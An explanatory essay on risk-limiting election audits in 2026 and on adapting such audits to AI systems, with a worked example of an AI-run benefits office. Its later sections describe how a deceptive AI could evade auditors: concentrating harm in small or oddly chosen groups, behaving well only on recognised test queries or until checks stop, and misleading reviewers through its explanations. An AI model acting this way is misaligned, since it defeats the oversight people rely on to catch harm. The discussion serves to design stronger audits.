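Georgia's law has already caused confusion. Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws* points out that the full hand count of the 2020 presidential race did not replace the reported totals. Both counts had the same winner, so nobody had to decide which one was official. If the hand count had favoured the other candidate, a court would probably have had to settle it.

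Texas lawmakers originally planned to require the audit before certification, but a 2025 bill dropped that requirement, according to Verified Voting's *Texas Audit Laws*. An audit after certification can still find a wrong winner, but the losing candidate might then have to go to court to overturn the official result. The current law requires every county to take part, including those that count ballots by hand, according to Texas Election Code's *Risk-Limiting Audit* (2026).

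Colorado passed its audit law in 2009 but didn't hold its first audit until 2017, because the technology took years to develop. CPR News (2022) reported that no audit there had ever led to a full recount. So Colorado's escalation rules were untested at that point.

### The audits of November 2026

Georgia used to audit one or two contests at a time. In 2026 the legislature extended the requirement to every congressional race and several statewide ones, and the state audited 20 contests: all 14 U.S. House races and six statewide races, including those for governor and U.S. Senate. The audits ran from November 12 to November 18. Forsyth County News' *It's official* (2026) reported that Georgia certified its results two days later.

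People counted 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots by hand. They checked some ballots for more than one contest, making 1,539,171 checks in total, each of one ballot in one contest. The hand counts agreed with the machines in 99.98 percent of these checks, and the risk limit was 5 percent, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026), which summarises the state's report.

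That leaves about 300 differences, which officials attributed to the normal error of counting by hand. Even if all of them were machine errors that moved a vote from the loser to the winner, errors at that rate would have added only about 0.04 percentage points to the winner's lead, so they could change the outcome only in an extraordinarily close race.

The audit is good evidence that the machines correctly counted what was on the paper. But it can't reveal misprints by the touchscreen devices, which produced 2,038,067 of the ballots that Wilson and colleagues counted from the May primary. Only 43,833 were marked by hand. Brad Raffensperger, the secretary of state, was therefore wrong to call the November audit "hard, mathematical proof that their vote is secure". The guarantee also depends on a complete list of ballots, and Stark found that Georgia didn't have one in 2020.

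Niesse, a reporter for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, described a similar dispute over an earlier Georgia audit, which critics said might not detect manipulated ballots. State officials answered that there was no evidence that anyone had ever tampered with the equipment during an election. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the critics' question of whether the audit would detect tampering if it happened.

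Texas held its first statewide risk-limiting audit on the U.S. Senate race, in which Democrat James Talarico beat Republican Ken Paxton by about 1.19 million votes, or 12 percentage points. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas Secretary of State Initiates Two Audits of the Nov. 3 Election* (2026) reprints the state's announcement. On November 18, officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice to select the ballots, and counties began pulling them.

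The state does not appear to have announced the audit's result by early December, so the audit can't yet count as evidence that Talarico won. When the result comes, it will have the same limitation as Georgia's, because most Texas counties use ballot-marking devices for all voters. A few counties also let people vote from their cars on machines that keep no paper record, and no audit can check those votes.

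Colorado has the strongest record of what voters chose. *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast* (Brown, 2026) reports that nearly 95 percent of its voters used mail ballots, which people normally mark with a pen. Teams with a member from each party compared sampled ballots with the machine's record of each one. They found no discrepancies caused by errors in the voting system, according to *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (Focal News, 2026).

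The state also says it has never found a discrepancy caused by equipment "not working as designed" since the audits began in 2017. This is reassuring but narrow, because a scanner with the wrong ballot layout, like the one in Candler County, Georgia, might still be working as designed. Colorado's mail ballots also travel to the county before anyone scans them, so its audits depend more on good custody than an audit of ballots scanned at the polling place would.

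### When paper changed the winner

No risk-limiting audit in the United States appears to have overturned a reported win, though other checks of paper ballots have done so, mostly in small local races.

In March 2012, officials in Palm Beach County, Florida, certified the wrong winners of two council seats in the village of Wellington because the software had matched vote totals to the wrong contests. A routine audit exposed the mistake, and a public hand count confirmed it. In 2019, touchscreen machines in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, credited a candidate for judge with 164 votes out of about 55,000 ballots. The machines had also printed each vote on paper, and the printouts showed that he had narrowly won.

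A 2022 case in DeKalb County, Georgia, is more worrying because the result looked plausible. The machines placed Michelle Long Spears third in a primary for county commissioner. She noticed that they had recorded no votes for her in several precincts, including her own. A hand count put her first, and she won the runoff. The programming had gone wrong after a candidate withdrew, much as it did in Candler County four years later. In both counties the printed words were right, so people could recover the votes.

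The result of Minnesota's 2008 Senate race changed for a different reason. Norm Coleman led by 215 votes before the hand recount, and Al Franken eventually won by 312. The scanners had worked well, but the race was so close that a few disputed marks and wrongly rejected absentee ballots could decide it.

These cases show that wrong results happen and that paper ballots can correct them. But an audit of the governor's race would have missed the errors in Wellington and DeKalb County. Spears had to find the DeKalb error herself. A candidate who was missing a few hundred votes in every precinct, rather than all of her votes in some precincts, would have had less reason to look.

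### Objections to checking only a sample

Several activists objected to the Texas audit. In *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, Radcliffe (2026) quotes Lara Logan, a former CBS correspondent, who called the audit "worse than useless" and wanted people to check every ballot. Joe Oltmann, a podcaster who has promoted disputed claims about the 2020 election, wrote, "A dice roll is not an audit."

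The objection to sampling is weak in this race. With a 12-point margin and a 5 percent risk limit, ballot polling takes an average of about 420 ballots out of roughly ten million. People who want more certainty can draw a larger sample. If the race were actually tied, fewer than 1 in 10,000 random samples of 1,000 ballots would show Talarico ahead by 12 points or more. Reading every ballot would give the exact totals, but like sampling, it would miss misprints.

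Oltmann also asked the state to publish every chain-of-custody record. That is a better point, because a sample can't confirm the result if someone has replaced the ballots. Logan wanted officials to check voters' citizenship and addresses too. Officials can't check either by counting ballots, even if they read all ten million instead of 420.

The Republican Party in Potter County, Texas, asked a federal court to order a hand count of every ballot in the state's federal races. Rice notes in *Despite decisive losses, GOP lawsuit continues to seek hand count* (2026) that no losing candidate had contested the outcome. Rice writes for Democracy Docket, a site founded by a Democratic election lawyer.

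In Colorado, Republicans in six counties refused to sign the results even though the audit had finished. Only a majority of each county's board has to sign, so the refusals had no effect. *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Boulder County's Republicans complained that the audit "only covered races won by wide margins". They also said the board couldn't verify custody, voters' signatures or the security of the software. Their representative on the board said he was not claiming anything had gone wrong, and the county clerk called the refusal a "political stunt".

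A clean audit of an easy race is weak evidence about a close one. In a comparison audit at a 5 percent risk limit, 30 matching ballots are enough to confirm a 20-point win. If those same ballots also included a race with a 1 percent margin, the sample would have an 86 percent chance of missing errors large enough to change that race's winner. The remedy is to audit the close races as well, which takes less work than counting every ballot by hand.

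### Whether audits persuade the public

In a survey experiment reported in *Trust in the Count*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2024) described election audits to 2,000 Americans and varied the details. Who conducted the audit and how officials announced its results affected respondents' confidence more than the size of the discrepancy the audit found.

People seem to judge an audit largely by who is running it, even though the risk limit depends entirely on what auditors find and what they do about it. Better statistics may therefore not settle arguments about elections. But the experiment used imaginary audits, and people may react differently when their own candidate has just lost.

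The hand count in Tarrant County may have changed some minds. KERA News reported that local Republicans had shelved a recent push to count future ballots by hand. They may have done so because the results matched, because the work was hard, or for some unrelated reason. If the count did persuade them, it was probably because they could take part in it rather than just read a published percentage. The Potter County lawsuit shows the count didn't persuade everyone in Texas.

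### What an outsider can check

Someone who trusts neither party can check parts of these audits without permission. Colorado publishes the random seed, the list of audited contests and the code of its audit software, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). Each county's audit board has one Democrat and one Republican, and the state publishes the audit reports, according to Gigafact's *Are Colorado election audits run solely by Democrats?* (2026).

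Georgia's counties must conduct the audit in public and release the details within 48 hours of finishing. In August, Fulton County's *Notice of Risk Limiting Audit* (2026) gave the place and dates of its November audit. Texas broadcast its dice roll live, and the Texas Election Code's *Publication of Results* (2026) requires the state to post the results online within three days of completing the audit.

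An outsider can use the published files to check the random draw and the arithmetic, but not whether a team read a ballot correctly or whether someone broke a seal overnight. Observers have to be present to check those things. It matters that they come from rival parties, because a voter who can't attend can then at least rely on people who wanted to find a mistake.

Outsiders usually have much less evidence to check when an AI company vouches for its own models. Anthropic reported that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined that claim in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

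METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A method that would give a reassuring answer whether or not there was a problem has the same defect as the tests of the Sarasota voting machines.

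METR saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This access improved the assessment, but the public can't check whether the examples were typical or how well METR interpreted them.

Anthropic may have good reasons to withhold such examples, since some could reveal how to evade its monitoring. It could still let outsiders check more, for example by publishing a cryptographic commitment to each recorded incident, as the refund company would for each case, and letting METR choose at random which ones to open. The public would then know that Anthropic hadn't picked the examples, but would still have to trust METR's reading of them.

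Even then, the review would lack the last step of an election audit, in which rules determine what happens if the sample fails to confirm the winner. A reviewer who finds a safety report inadequate can publish that opinion, but the company can carry on as before unless it or a regulator has agreed on the consequences beforehand.

### Which AI decisions can wait

Georgia had 17 days between its election and certification, and the winners took office after that. An AI agent may pay a refund, change a program and email a customer within a minute. An audit at the end of the month can show that these actions were wrong, but by then they have already affected people.

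A company can create a similar pause for some actions:

| Action | How to keep it provisional | What remains if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a refund | Let the customer's claim stay open until the audit ends | The company can pay late, but the customer has gone without the money |
| Paying a refund | Hold the payment for a few days | The company may never get the money back |
| Changing a program | Try it on a few users and keep the old version | The company can restore the old version, but can't recall data the new one leaked |
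| Deleting a customer's records | Hide them for 60 days before erasing them | After that, nothing unless a copy exists |
| Emailing an outsider | Hold the message for approval | The company can send a correction, but the recipient has read the email |

If the refund company held every payment until a monthly audit, some customers would wait more than a month for their money. It could audit each day's decisions separately, but auditors would then have to read many more cases in total. At a reported compliance rate of 97 percent, 155 correctly marked cases are enough for a month of 10,000 decisions. Checking each day's 333 decisions separately would take about 115 cases a day, or about 3,450 over the month.

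It makes sense to hold only the decisions that are hard to reverse. The company could refuse refunds immediately but tell customers the refusal is provisional. It could pay small refunds immediately, because it can afford to lose the money, and hold payments above $500 until a person has looked at them.

### What a full recount of AI work would cost

If the sample doesn't confirm that the agents met the 95 percent standard, people have to read all 10,000 cases. At six minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours, or $40,000 if a clerk costs $40 an hour, compared with about $620 for the sample of 155 cases. The company can probably afford an occasional full recount, but it needs enough people who know the policy to do one.

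For an AI system that makes ten million decisions a month, a recount at the same pace would take a million hours, which is a month of full-time work for about 6,000 clerks. A company that has replaced its clerks with AI won't have them, so its promise to recount everything would be worth little.

A company can avoid reading the cases outside the sample by deciding in advance that a month counts as failed unless the audit confirms it. If the agents missed the standard, the chance that the month passes is still at most 5 percent. The company would sometimes fail a month in which the agents had met the standard, but this might mean only that people handle the refunds for a few weeks. A town couldn't use this rule to elect a mayor, because it can't leave the winner undecided and removing a rightful winner would be unacceptable.

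The rule must be binding, just as the result of a hand count must be. The company should put in writing what happens after a failed month, such as agents losing the power to refuse refunds on their own, and give the decision to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the savings. If a manager can dismiss a bad sample as unlucky and keep the agents running, the 5 percent limit has no effect.

Failing the month doesn't help the customers whom the agents wrongly refused. To find them, the company could reread only the refusals, which may be a small share of the cases, or invite every refused customer to ask for a human decision. The second option costs less but misses people who don't reply.

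### Actions that nobody can undo

A company whose AI takes an action that can't be reversed is in the same position as Carteret County after it lost its votes. Even perfect evidence of what went wrong won't repair the damage.

Random sampling is a poor safeguard for irreversible actions, even when the check happens before the action. Suppose an agent permanently erases 200 customer records a month, and two of the erasures are mistakes. If a person checks a random 20 of the erasures beforehand, each mistake has a 90 percent chance of being missed. A standard of 95 percent accuracy would allow ten such mistakes a month, which might be fine for late refunds but not for medical files.

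People have to check every irreversible action before the agent takes it, or the company has to block the agent from taking such actions. Checking works only if there are few enough actions for people to read each one properly. Blocking is more reliable because nobody has to notice a bad request in time. For example, the company can deny the agent's account permission to erase files.

When a harmful action gets through, the company can still tell the people affected, compensate them and stop the agent from doing it again. Speed matters. Anthropic took more than two months to tell the Philadelphia police about its model's false tip. It could not unsend the tip, but an earlier call would have ended any risk of detectives acting on it.

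## A worked audit of an AI-run benefits office

A hypothetical state office helps people on low incomes pay their rent. An AI system decides all 200,000 claims the office receives in a year. It reads each claimant's signed form, payslips and rental agreement, decides whether the person qualifies and for how much, and writes a short explanation. At the end of the year, the office reports that fewer than 2 percent of these decisions were wrong.

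No such office exists, but auditors could use election officials' methods to check its claim that fewer than 2 percent of its decisions were wrong, with a risk limit of 5 percent. The signed forms and documents are the independent record, kept in an archive where the AI can open files but not edit them.

### Who sets the 2 percent

In an election, the margin determines how much error matters. A benefits office has no margin, so someone has to decide how many wrong decisions are too many. In this example, a 2 percent threshold allows up to 3,999 wrong decisions.

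Two large public programs already have thresholds of this kind. Congress set a 6 percent threshold for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food aid program. USDA (2026), which runs the program, put the national error rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62 percent, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments. States at or above 6 percent will have to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of their benefit costs, in most cases as soon as October 2027.

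The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, uses an error threshold of 2 percent. *The devil in the details* (Apelblat, 2026) reports that the court estimated a 3.8 percent error level for 2025 from a random sample. The court gave EU spending an "adverse" opinion for the seventh year in a row. The European Commission uses a different method and gets different figures, which the court regards as minimums.

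Both rates are shares of money, so they aren't directly comparable to the benefits office's error rate, which is a share of decisions. But they show that programs run by people can miss their thresholds by a wide margin. A legislature could therefore measure the error rate of the office's human clerks before the AI replaces them, and require the AI to do better. It shouldn't let the office or the AI's vendor set the threshold, because both would benefit from a loose one.

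The legislature also has to define a wrong decision. Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* notes that the SNAP error rate for fiscal 2017 counted only errors above $38. The rent office might count a decision as wrong if the AI refused someone who qualified, paid someone who didn't, or set the monthly amount more than $40 too high or too low. That rule treats wrongly refusing a family all help the same as overpaying one by $50. If the legislature considers wrongful refusals worse, it can set a lower threshold for them and require a separate audit of refusals.

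### From the first claim to the last case

The audit then takes six steps:

1. Before the year begins, the legislature fixes the threshold, the risk limit, the definition of a wrong decision, and what happens if the auditors can't confirm the result.
2. During the year, the post room and the website number every claim on arrival, and the archive stores the originals.
3. After December 31, the office publishes the list of claim numbers with a cryptographic commitment to each decision. Auditors compare the list with the bank's payments.
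4. The office and a claimants' group roll dice in public, and a published program uses the result to pick claims. Each draw is from the full list, so a claim can come up twice, in which case it counts twice.
5. A reviewer who works for neither the office nor the AI company decides each case from the original documents, and only then looks at the AI's decision. If the documents are missing, the decision counts as wrong.
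6. The auditors update a running value after each case and stop when it reaches 20.

The auditors start by assuming that the office failed, with at least 2 percent of its decisions wrong. To choose their bets, they guess that the true figure is 0.5 percent. The value starts at 1, and they multiply it as follows:

- For a correct decision: 0.995/0.98, or about 1.0153
- For a wrong decision: 0.005/0.02, or 0.25

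If exactly 2 percent of decisions are wrong, the average multiplier is 0.98 × 1.0153 + 0.02 × 0.25 = 1. If more are wrong, the average is below 1. By the same betting argument as in a ballot audit, the product of the multipliers then has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 in a year that failed the standard.

A single wrong decision cuts the value by three quarters, and it takes about 91 correct ones to make up for it:

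| Wrong decisions found | Correct decisions needed | Total cases read |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 198 | 198 |
| 1 | 289 | 290 |
| 2 | 380 | 382 |
| 3 | 472 | 475 |
| 5 | 654 | 659 |

If the AI gets 0.5 percent of its decisions wrong, the audit takes about 370 cases on average. At half an hour per case, that is about 185 hours of work, compared with 100,000 hours to read every case. A stricter threshold requires a larger sample. If the bets again assume an error rate one quarter of the threshold, the audit needs at least 65 correct cases for a 6 percent threshold and at least 397 for a 1 percent threshold.

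### When the value never reaches 20

Suppose the auditors can afford to read 1,000 cases. Their chance of confirming the standard depends on how many decisions were really wrong:

| Decisions really wrong | Chance of reaching 20 within 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97% |
| 1% | 58% |
| 1.5% | 19% |
| 2% | less than 5% |
| 4% | less than 0.1% |

An office that gets 1.5 percent of its decisions wrong meets the standard, but this audit will usually fail to confirm it, partly because the bets are suited to an error rate of 0.5 percent. With these multipliers, the value tends to shrink if more than about 1.1 percent of decisions are wrong. If the auditors expect 1 percent, they can use multipliers of 0.99/0.98 for a correct decision and 0.5 for a wrong one. The shortest possible audit then takes 296 cases instead of 198, but the average at a true error rate of 1 percent falls from about 2,550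 cases to about 960. As in a ballot audit, they have to choose each bet before seeing the case it applies to.

A value below 20 after 1,000 cases doesn't prove that the office failed. The office probably met the standard if the reviewers found ten wrong decisions, which would give a value of about 3, and probably didn't if they found 30.

The auditors may read more cases and keep updating the same running value, but they may not throw the sample away and start again. An office with exactly 2 percent of its decisions wrong has nearly a 5 percent chance of passing with each new sample. If a manager could replace a bad sample up to four times, the chance of passing at least once would be about 23 percent.

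When the money for reading runs out, the legislature's rule applies. It could require people to decide all 200,000 claims again, which would take about 55 reviewers a year. It could instead treat the year as failed, as the refund company would treat a failed month, and have people reread only the refusals. If there were 30,000 refusals, eight reviewers could finish within a year. They should start with anyone facing eviction, because a year is a long time to wait for rent money. Rereading the refusals would miss people the AI accepted but paid too little.

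### When reviewers make mistakes

So far we have assumed that the reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose instead that they miss a quarter of the AI's wrong decisions, perhaps because the rules on shared housing are complicated. If 2 percent of decisions are wrong, the reviewers will mark only 1.5 percent as wrong. The chance of confirming the failed year within 1,000 cases then rises from less than 5 percent to 19 percent. If they miss half, the chance rises to 58 percent, and with no limit on the number of cases, they would almost certainly confirm the year eventually.

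Reviewers can also mark correct decisions as wrong. If they do this once in 100 cases, an office with a true error rate of 0.5 percent appears to have a rate of about 1.5 percent. Its chance of passing falls from 97 percent to 19 percent. This is unfair to the office, but it doesn't make the audit more likely to pass a bad result.

Having a senior reviewer recheck every case marked as an error can remove false alarms, but it is dangerous if nobody rechecks the cases marked correct, because the second review can then only lower the measured error rate. If senior reviewers wrongly overturn half of the real errors, the effect is the same as if the first reviewers had missed them.

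American states did something like this with food aid. States review a sample of their own SNAP cases, and the federal government checks some of the reviews. States could earn a bonus for a low error rate or face a penalty for a high one. *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate* (2015), a report by the USDA's inspector general, found that this conflict of interest left the system open to abuse, that federal oversight was inadequate, and that the process understated the national error rate.

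In Wisconsin, the alleged practices included giving error cases extra scrutiny to overturn or drop them. USDA OIG (2021) also lists leaving verifying information out of documents that federal reviewers could see. According to the Justice Department, the state received bonuses for 2009, 2010 and 2011 that it was not entitled to. Wisconsin agreed to pay nearly $7 million, and Virginia paid more than $7 million in a similar case. USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates* explains that the department found data problems in 42 of 53 state agencies and could not calculate a national error rate for fiscal 2015.

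The rent office's auditors should therefore send a random selection of cases for a second review, whatever the first reviewer decided, and hide the first decision from the second reviewer. They can also plant cases with known errors to measure how many the reviewers miss. If they are confident that reviewers miss no more than a quarter of errors, they can test whether the *visible* error rate is below 1.5 percent instead of 2 percent. The multipliers become 0.995/0.985 and one third. The audit then takes at least 297 cases, and each error adds about 109 more. This adjustment restores the 5 percent limit only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

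### When the system changes during the year

Unlike ballots, which stay the same after voting ends, an AI system may change between January and December. Its supplier may replace the model, or someone at the office may rewrite its instructions.

If the auditors wait until the year is over and draw from all 200,000 claims, the test still works, however many versions of the AI were used, because the decisions have already been made. But the year's average can hide a bad period. Suppose the AI gets 0.5 percent of decisions wrong until the end of September, when an update raises this to 5 percent. If claims arrive evenly, there are 750 wrong decisions in the first nine months and 2,500 in the last three. Together, these are 1.6 percent of the year's decisions, so the office still meets its standard.

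Spreading the reading over the year can break the guarantee, although it gives the reviewers steady work and lets them report problems sooner. Suppose the error rate is 0.5 percent until the end of June and 5 percent afterwards. The year's total is 5,500 wrong decisions, or 2.75 percent, so the year fails. If the auditors read 1,000 cases by the end of June, they have about a 97 percent chance of reaching 20 and stopping before the error rate rises. The office would then report good evidence about the first half of the year as evidence about the whole year.

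The safest solution is to audit each version as a separate system. Even if the supplier updated the model every month, the 12 audits could finish with as few as 2,376 cases in total, although they would need about 4,400 on average at an error rate of 0.5 percent. Auditors would need to know when each version started. The office should get those dates from the supplier or from a separate system that logs which model answered each request, because the AI may not have reliable information about its updates.

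An audit of last year's decisions also can't cover next year's. A new version of the model might be better or worse. Even the same model may make more mistakes if the claimants change, for example if rents rise and thousands of people with irregular earnings apply for the first time.

### Twenty bad decisions, or one

A standard of fewer than 2 percent wrong leaves room for some terrible decisions. Suppose 20 of the 200,000 are so bad that nobody would accept even one of them. A sample of 198 cases has about a 2 percent chance of including any of the 20. If a sample has *n* cases out of *N*, and *K* of the *N* are bad, the chance of missing them all is roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)^*K*. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, auditors need these samples:

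| Bad decisions among 200,000 | Cases to read |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | about 150 |
| 400 | about 1,500 |
| 20 | about 28,000 |
| 1 | 190,000 |

Finding a single bad decision takes 95 percent of the work of reading every decision. No better test can avoid this if the bad one looks like all the others until someone reads it.

Sampling suits elections because a cheat has to alter many votes to gain anything. In a contest with 200,000 ballots and a 1 percent margin, the software would have to switch about 1,000 votes to change the winner. In a benefits office, a single wrong decision can do harm, and a cheat can profit from each one. Suppose someone tampers with the AI so that it approves 1,000 claims with obviously forged payslips, at $900 each. The cheat makes $900,000, but only 0.5 percent of decisions are wrong. If the AI makes no other mistakes, the audit will probably confirm, correctly, that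 the office met its standard.

Auditors would still have a good chance of noticing the fraud, because about 63 percent of the time at least one forged claim would be among the first 198 cases. They should therefore investigate the cause of every error they find, as well as multiplying by 0.25. One forged payslip that the AI accepted would be a reason to search the whole archive for others like it.

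Reviewers can also read more of the cases where a mistake would do the most damage. If 2,000 claimants sent in eviction notices, reviewers could read all of those claims in 1,000 hours. If the 20 terrible decisions were all among them, a random sample of 280 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar and Xu, 2023) adapts risk-limiting audits to financial transactions by making some entries more likely to be drawn than others. The method estimates what fraction of the money is misstated, to a chosen accuracy and confidence. An AI system's predictions of which entries are wrong can guide the draw. Good predictions save a lot of reading, and if the predictions are unrelated to the real errors, the method reduces their influence on the draw.

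This helps only if people know beforehand where the risks are. It also can't reveal an act not on the list of claims, such as emailing 200,000 people's bank details to a stranger. The office has to prevent such acts.

### Looking where the errors are likely to be

An average error rate can also hide a group of claimants whose claims the AI often gets wrong. Suppose 10,000 people fill in their forms by hand, and the AI gets 15 percent of those claims wrong because it misreads the writing. If it gets only 0.5 percent of the other 190,000 claims wrong, the overall error rate is 1.2 percent, well within the standard.

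An auditor who suspects this would rather read handwritten forms than sample from all the claims. If the first few are fine, the auditor might try another group, then others. Such a search normally invalidates the statistics, because anyone who looks in enough places will find an unlucky streak. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows how auditors can choose each case in light of earlier results, stop whenever they like, and still limit the chance of a false alarm.

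They keep two running values. The first is a bet against the AI. It starts by assuming that every group containing at least, say, 5 percent of cases meets the threshold. In the rent office, an auditor who suspects a 15 percent error rate on handwritten forms would multiply this value by 0.15/0.02 = 7.5 for each wrong decision and by 0.85/0.98 = 0.87 for each correct one. If the suspicion is right, the value will reach 20 after roughly 20 cases. If no large group fails, the auditor can't expect to win the bet on average, whichever cases they choose.

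The second running value is a bet against the auditor. It tests the assumption that the auditor's search will find a failing group, and the AI passes if the evidence makes that implausible. The auditor has to set the number of cases in advance and use them all before testing this assumption. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test could usefully declare a pass sooner, since the search might be about to succeed.

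They tried the method on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by simulating models that did badly on some of the chemistry questions. Across 100 simulated audits for each setting, an automated auditor that adapted to each answer found the weakness much more often than auditors with a fixed plan. An auditor with knowledge of where to look needed only 15 to 25 questions. The fixed plans often passed models that had a real weakness, and those passes were correct only in the narrow sense that the particular search had not found it.

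The second test used a real AI system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88 percent of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58 to 100 percent across 28 categories. The automated auditor started with no information about which categories were weak, but it learned to draw more of its cases from those categories.

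An AI trying to deceive its auditors could exploit several of the method's assumptions. It could keep its bad decisions within groups smaller than 5 percent, which in the rent office means fewer than 10,000 claims. It could also pick its victims by something no auditor would think to examine, such as the third letter of their street name. The proof that a pass means the AI is sound in every large group assumes that the search would eventually home in on any failing group, but a real search might never try grouping claims that way. The method also assumes that the quality of an answer depends only on the case. If the auditor sends new test cases to a live system, an AI that recognises them can answer only those carefully.

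The ordinary random draw is a useful addition because it measures the overall error rate even if the AI used a secret rule to choose whom to harm. It can't identify which group is harmed.

### Letting AI judges steer the human checks

The office could ask other AI models to judge all 200,000 decisions and have people check only some of them. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method for this that doesn't require the AI judges to be accurate.

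A computer picks cases at random for a person to judge, and every case has some chance of being picked. The chance is higher when earlier human answers suggest that people's verdicts on a case are hard to predict. To correct for these unequal chances, a case that had a one in ten chance of selection counts as ten cases. The judges' scores on all the other cases then make the estimate more precise. The result is a range for the true average that stays valid throughout the audit, so people can stop as soon as the range is narrow enough.

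One experiment used Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Gao and colleagues estimated how often an AI model picks the same answer as the human voter, which was about 62 percent of the time. With three cheap AI judges to guide the checks, their method needed about 870 human labels to estimate this rate to within a range ten percentage points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. For a sample of political news articles the figures were 483 and 566, and for headlines that might be misinformation they were 616 and 742.

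These savings are useful but modest, and a range ten points wide would not help an office that needs to distinguish 1 percent from 2. Gao and colleagues also simulated bad judges, giving them all the same bias, strongly correlating their errors, and making them all fail on the same 8 percent of cases. The ranges still contained the true average at least as often as guaranteed, because the guarantee comes from the random draw. In another simulation, the intuitive approach of sending people the cases on which the judges disagreed worked markedly worse than picking cases at random.

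Fooled judges can therefore waste reviewers' time without making the estimate wrong. They can also help an AI conceal rare acts. Suppose people check a fifth of the rent office's decisions, but each decision that looks safe has only a 2 percent chance of being checked. If the AI's explanations make its 20 terrible decisions look safe, people have a 33 percent chance of checking at least one of them. If people chose a fifth of the decisions at random, the chance would be 99 percent.

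The method has other assumptions that a deceptive AI could violate more directly. It treats the human labels as free of error, so if the AI's explanation misleads the reviewer, the reviewer's mistake becomes part of the estimate. Hiding the explanation until the reviewer has decided the case would prevent this. The method also assumes that the mix of cases and the AI's behaviour stay the same. An AI that behaved well until people stopped checking would break that assumption, as would an ordinary software update. Gao and colleagues name both changing conditions and inconsistent human labels as problems for future work. Finally, the random choices have to stay secret until the AI has made its decision.

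### Auditing by sending questions

The rent office's auditors can read the original documents, but many outside auditors can only submit cases to the AI and look at its answers. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, studied how many queries it takes to tell whether a system treats two groups differently, and how much it helps to have more access.

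They trained small neural networks on two sets of census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The auditors checked a rule that the rates of positive answers for men and women may differ by at most five percentage points. They queried the model about randomly chosen people one at a time, up to 4,000, and stopped when the evidence favoured either compliance or a violation. The auditors saw only the yes or no answer in one version, the model's probability in another, and the raw number from which the model calculates that probability in a third.

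Audits that used yes or no answers needed an average of 191 queries to detect a true gap of 17 points, while audits that used the raw numbers needed 77. For a gap of 9 points, the averages were 2,349 and 708. A second rule compared only people who actually earned more than $50,000. One model broke that rule with a gap of 7.5 points, but 80 percent of the yes or no audits ended without an answer, and using the raw numbers didn't resolve the question either.

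The method offers less protection than a risk-limiting audit. Pitsiorlas and colleagues say their stopping points are practical settings without an exact guarantee. In one of the eight yes-or-no setups they tested, the auditor wrongly failed a compliant model in 2 of 20 runs. Most of the other misses were inconclusive results, which a regulator could handle by demanding more queries. When the auditors used the whole budget instead of stopping early, they were right in at least 95 percent of runs in every setup.

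An AI could game the audit more easily here than in the rent office. The method assumes a fixed model that gives auditors the same answers as everyone else. A model that could distinguish an auditor's queries from real applications could treat men and women alike during the audit and differently afterwards. It could also report probabilities that have little to do with its decisions, which would mislead an auditor given access to them. Pitsiorlas and colleagues point out that the audits of probabilities and raw numbers are only stand-ins for an audit of the decisions.

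Auditors can avoid the first problem by sampling decisions the AI has already made about real people, since it can't redo them. To apply the second rule, they also need to know who really qualified, which for the rent office means going back to the signed forms.
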